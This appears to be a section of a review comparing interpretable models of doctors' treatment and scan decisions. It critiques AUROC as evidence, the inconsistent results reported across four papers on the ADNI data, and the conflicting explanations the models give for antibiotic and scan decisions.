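The best readable model was within 0.01 of the recurrent network on all four tasks. For arthritis and COPD, that model was an ordinary decision tree with hand-made summaries. A readable model can therefore predict almost as well as a black box, often without a learned memory.

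POETREE's tree did less well, with an AUROC of 0.90 for arthritis and 0.82 for COPD. An ordinary tree that used only the last treatment had 0.95 for COPD. POETREE's AUROC for sepsis was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.86). The wide interval fits Pace and colleagues' remark that training is temperamental. Matsson and colleagues tried only five random settings per split, so more careful tuning might have helped.

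### How a model can score 0.95 and miss every switch

A high AUROC is weak evidence of a good explanation. In the arthritis column, predicting from the last treatment alone gives an AUROC of 0.947, and adding 33 facts about the patient raises it only to 0.956.

Suppose half of all patients take drug A and half take drug B, and doctors change the drug at 5% of visits. A model uses only the last drug to predict the next one. To calculate its AUROC, we pick one visit where the doctor prescribed A and one where the doctor prescribed B. If neither doctor changed the drug (probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025), the model ranks the two visits correctly. If exactly one doctor changed it (probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095), the model gives both visits the same score, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95.

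If we score only the visits where the drug changed, the same model has an AUROC of 0, because it ranks every pair in the wrong order. A perfect model of the switches could raise the overall score by only 0.05.

Matsson and colleagues looked for this weakness in the sepsis data. Early in treatment, previous doses predicted the next ones poorly. At the first step there are no previous doses, so the researchers entered zero for everyone, and a model that used only previous doses could not rank the patients. Previous doses became a good predictor later, perhaps because patients had stabilised and doctors were repeating the treatment.

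Patients were also grouped by how fast their condition was changing, as measured by a standard warning score. For the two groups that were improving or deteriorating fastest, a regression on the previous doses scored 9 to 11% below the prototype model. For the two steadier groups, the gap was about 7%. Adding the current measurements to the regression reduced the gap to 3 to 4% in all four groups. Previous doses are therefore least informative for patients whose condition is changing fastest, and these are the patients whose treatment most needs explaining.

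Small differences in AUROC can also hide large errors over a whole course of treatment. One way to measure these errors is to divide 1 by the probability the model gave each recorded action, then multiply the results. If a model gives nine repeat prescriptions a probability of 0.95 each and the one switch a probability of 0.01, the product is about 159. If it gives the switch a probability of 0.2, the product is about 8. In the arthritis data, this product grew much faster for regressions without running summaries than for one that included them, although their AUROCs were nearly the same.

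Matsson and colleagues then scored decision trees only at visits where the arthritis treatment changed. A nearly optimal tree needed about 30 leaves, which they thought might make the whole tree hard to understand. A single path is much easier to follow, since each path in a balanced tree of that size has only about five checks. The 30-leaf figure is rough because it comes from one split of the data.

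At these visits, a simple regression usually predicted the same treatment as the recurrent network, but it confused one of the rarer drug combinations with more common treatments. This error matters more than its small effect on the average suggests, because people often want unusual choices explained.

### One set of scans, four papers

Four papers report AUROCs for predicting the ADNI scans:

| Model | Hüyük and colleagues, 2021 | Pace and colleagues, 2022 | Deuschel and colleagues, 2024 | Matsson and colleagues, 2024 |
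|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.60 | 0.44 | – | – |
| POETREE, before simplification | – | 0.62 | – | 0.63 |
| CPR | – | – | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | – | – | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Recurrent network | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Patients | 1,626 | 1,625 | 1,605 | 1,605 |

Deuschel and colleagues compared their results with INTERPOLE and POETREE by copying the scores from the earlier papers. In that comparison, logistic regression scored 0.66 and beat both specialised models. This weakens the case for using them, since regression is older, simpler and at least as easy to read.

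Comparisons between columns are unreliable. All four papers used a recurrent network, and its score ranges from 0.59 to 0.72. That difference of 0.13 is much larger than the 0.04 between regression and POETREE. The comparison within the last column is fairer, and regression still scores higher there than POETREE's tree, but only when it has running totals. With just the current measurements and the last scan, regression's AUROC is 0.57. Deuschel and colleagues' regression reached 0.66 with apparently similar information, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

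INTERPOLE changes more than any other model in the table, falling from 0.60 to 0.44, which is slightly worse than chance. Pace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.04, so their version may have learned nothing useful about who gets a scan. The two papers share an author and used almost the same number of patients, so the sample is unlikely to be the cause. Training is a more likely cause, because INTERPOLE's fitting procedure starts from random values and can reach different solutions.

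How researchers divide the patients can also affect the scores. Deuschel and colleagues drew ten bootstrap samples and split each one into training, validation and test sets. A bootstrap sample normally contains some patients more than once. If they drew theirs in the usual way and did not keep each patient's copies in the same set, about half of the test patients would also have been in the training set. That would favour flexible models, which can memorise individual cases. It could be one reason why CPR and the recurrent network both scored lower when Matsson and colleagues tested them.

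The choice of inputs is harder to assess. When Deuschel and colleagues added age and sex, CPR's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.76. Matsson and colleagues already included both, along with education, marital status and a genetic risk factor, yet CPR reached only 0.69.

The better models may be learning when the study schedules scans. The regression with running totals has an AUROC of 0.65, but replacing the totals with averages or maximums lowers it to about 0.57. The totals of normal, questionable and severe ratings add up to the number of visits so far, which the averages and maximums don't show. ADNI schedules scans by month, so the visit number should help to predict them. Consistent with this, Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each combination of inputs at each visit and reached 0.71, almost as high as CPR.

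Matsson and colleagues see no clear evidence of missing variables, because the data include what a model needs to represent a published guideline for diagnosing mild impairment. But a clinical guideline does not include a research study's schedule, so the schedule could still be a cause of the low scores.

### When the reasons conflict

Models with similar scores can rely on different factors for the same decision. Pace and colleagues found that temperature and white blood cell count matter most in decisions about antibiotics. They note that this agrees with the outcome-based rewards of Bica and colleagues, and with the clinical signs of infection. In CPR, the earlier prescription matters most, and high creatinine makes another day of antibiotics less likely once treatment has begun.

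The models conflict partly because their inputs differ. Unlike CPR's network, POETREE does not take the recorded prescriptions as an input, so it could not split on whether the patient was already taking antibiotics and could only infer this from the measurements. The outcome-based rewards also give weights only to measurements such as temperature. The two methods' agreement on temperature is therefore weaker support than it seems, because neither could have included the earlier prescription.

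Deuschel and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82 for CPR against 0.68 for POETREE, but the recurrent network's AUROC also rose, from 0.67 in Pace and colleagues' experiments to 0.83 in Deuschel and colleagues' experiments. Most of CPR's improvement may therefore come from changes in the data or the training rather than from the model itself. Even including haemoglobin, a nearly redundant measurement, lowers CPR's AUROC to about 0.80 and raises the fixed regression's from 0.57 to 0.60.

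Both accounts could also be partly right. Fever is a good reason to start antibiotics, an unfinished course to continue them, and kidney trouble to stop. One could test this on patients already on antibiotics. If doctors mainly follow the signs of infection, they should tend to stop when the fever has gone and creatinine is normal, and to continue when the fever persists and creatinine is high. If they mainly worry about the kidneys, they should tend to do the reverse. Neither Pace and colleagues nor Deuschel and colleagues report this comparison.

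The models also differ on scans. For a patient with a "questionable" rating whose last scan showed a small hippocampus, POETREE recommends another scan to monitor the disease, as it did for Patient B. In CPR, another scan is less likely after a small hippocampus than after an average-sized one. Deuschel and colleagues explain that a small hippocampus already points strongly to dementia, so another scan would add less information.

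Both models might still predict a scan for this patient, but the small hippocampus counts toward a scan in one model and against it in the other. Both explanations make medical sense, so plausibility is a weak test of whether an explanation is correct.

### Do the models flag the same late scans?

INTERPOLE and POETREE seem to agree on how common late scans are. Using INTERPOLE, Hüyük and colleagues found them in 6.5% of patients. Using POETREE, Pace and colleagues found them in 6.7%, which they call comparable. But Pace and colleagues do not report whether the two models flagged the same patients, which a hospital would need to know to review individual cases.

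With about 1,625 patients, the rates correspond to roughly 106 and 109 people. The rates would be the same whether the models agreed as much as possible, with about 106 people on both lists, or made unrelated choices, with about 7 expected on both.

The definitions give some reason to expect different lists. INTERPOLE's measure counts a late scan only if it made one diagnosis nearly certain, so a late scan that left the diagnosis uncertain could count under POETREE's measure but not under INTERPOLE's. POETREE's measure requires 90% certainty that the doctor would order the missing scan, while INTERPOLE's requires only that a scan was the more likely choice.

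Both models identified more late scans among older patients. INTERPOLE also identified more among patients with signs of impairment at the first visit. But Pace and colleagues report that when these patients missed a scan that POETREE predicted, they usually did not get a later scan to make up for it, so most of these cases would not count as late. The two lists therefore probably differ for patients with early symptoms.

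### All the approaches side by side

Published comparisons tend to favor the authors' own method. Hüyük and colleagues say INTERPOLE makes no assumptions about beliefs or policies. A year later, Pace and colleagues list two assumptions for INTERPOLE and none for their own method, POETREE. But POETREE also makes assumptions, such as that a small tree and a short memory are enough to represent the doctors' rule.

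The table below applies the four tests to all the approaches. "Yes" means that a method can supply an answer, not that the answer is true of the person.

| Approach | Factors in this case | Why not the other action | What would have changed it | How it can be unfaithful | Main assumptions | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural behavioural cloning | No | Only the odds | Only by rerunning the clone | It may rely on past actions that the person ignored | The record contains every cause | Records |
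| Feature matching and GAIL | No | No | No | Equal totals can hide different choices; GAIL matches actions, not reasons | The features cover what matters (feature matching) | Records and live trials |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | No | Q-values, which may only restate the odds | Only with a model of beliefs | Many rewards fit | Nearly optimal choices | Records and the environment dynamics |
| Outcome-based rewards | Yes, as predicted outcomes | Yes | Partly, because a black box makes the predictions | Hidden causes can look like preferences | No hidden confounders | Records with outcomes |
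| Inverse bounded rational control | Yes, as beliefs | Yes | Yes, by recalculating | A wrong reward can look like a bias | A known reward and listed states | Records |
| INTERPOLE | Yes, as beliefs | Yes, by the boundary | Yes, by recalculating | Different beliefs can fit | Listed states and few variables | Records |
| POETREE | Yes | Yes, by comparing paths | Yes for today's entries; past ones need a rerun | The readable tree differs from the trained one | A small tree and a short memory are enough | Records |
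| CPR | Yes, for today's measurements | Yes | Yes for today's measurements; past ones need a rerun | A black box chooses the weights | A weighted sum fits each visit | Records with enough similar histories |
| Simple model with hand-made summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | It may rely on past actions that the person ignored | The analyst chose the right summaries | Records |
| Readable copy of an AI agent | Yes, for the copy | Yes, for the copy | Yes, and a rerun of the agent can check it | The copy can be right for the wrong reason | The features include what the agent uses | An agent that the researcher can rerun |
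| Readable program that acts as the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, exactly | A reader can misunderstand it | The available building blocks are enough | A simulator or demonstrations |

A reader can answer the first three questions directly from the simple model with hand-made summaries. In Matsson and colleagues' tests, this model was often nearly as accurate as the more elaborate ones, but someone has to decide in advance which parts of the past to include in the summaries.

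In every row, the explanation depends on a vocabulary the analyst chose: disease states for INTERPOLE, recorded measurements for POETREE, and predicted outcomes for the outcome-based rewards. If a decision was made for a reason outside that vocabulary, the model attributes the effects of that reason to something else.

INTERPOLE and POETREE did not use the patient's age, and both found more late scans among older patients. When Deuschel and colleagues gave CPR the patient's age, it learned that patients over 70 are less likely to have a scan. The same missing scan can therefore be classed as a departure from normal practice if the model leaves out age, but not if the model includes it. A hospital using a model without age might investigate a case that it might never notice using a model with age, though neither model shows whether the doctor was right to skip the scan.

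None of the studies of doctors' records compared its explanations with the reasons of the doctors who made the decisions. Hüyük and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the true beliefs behind the ADNI scans. Matsson and colleagues aimed to compare how well the models fit, not how well people understand them. Deuschel and colleagues used the medical literature to interpret their coefficients. In the two surveys, clinicians judged only how clear the displays were.

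Pace and colleagues also tried starting the training from a tree based on a published guideline. The resulting tree and one trained from scratch both had an AUROC of 0.62, so the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors had the guideline in mind.
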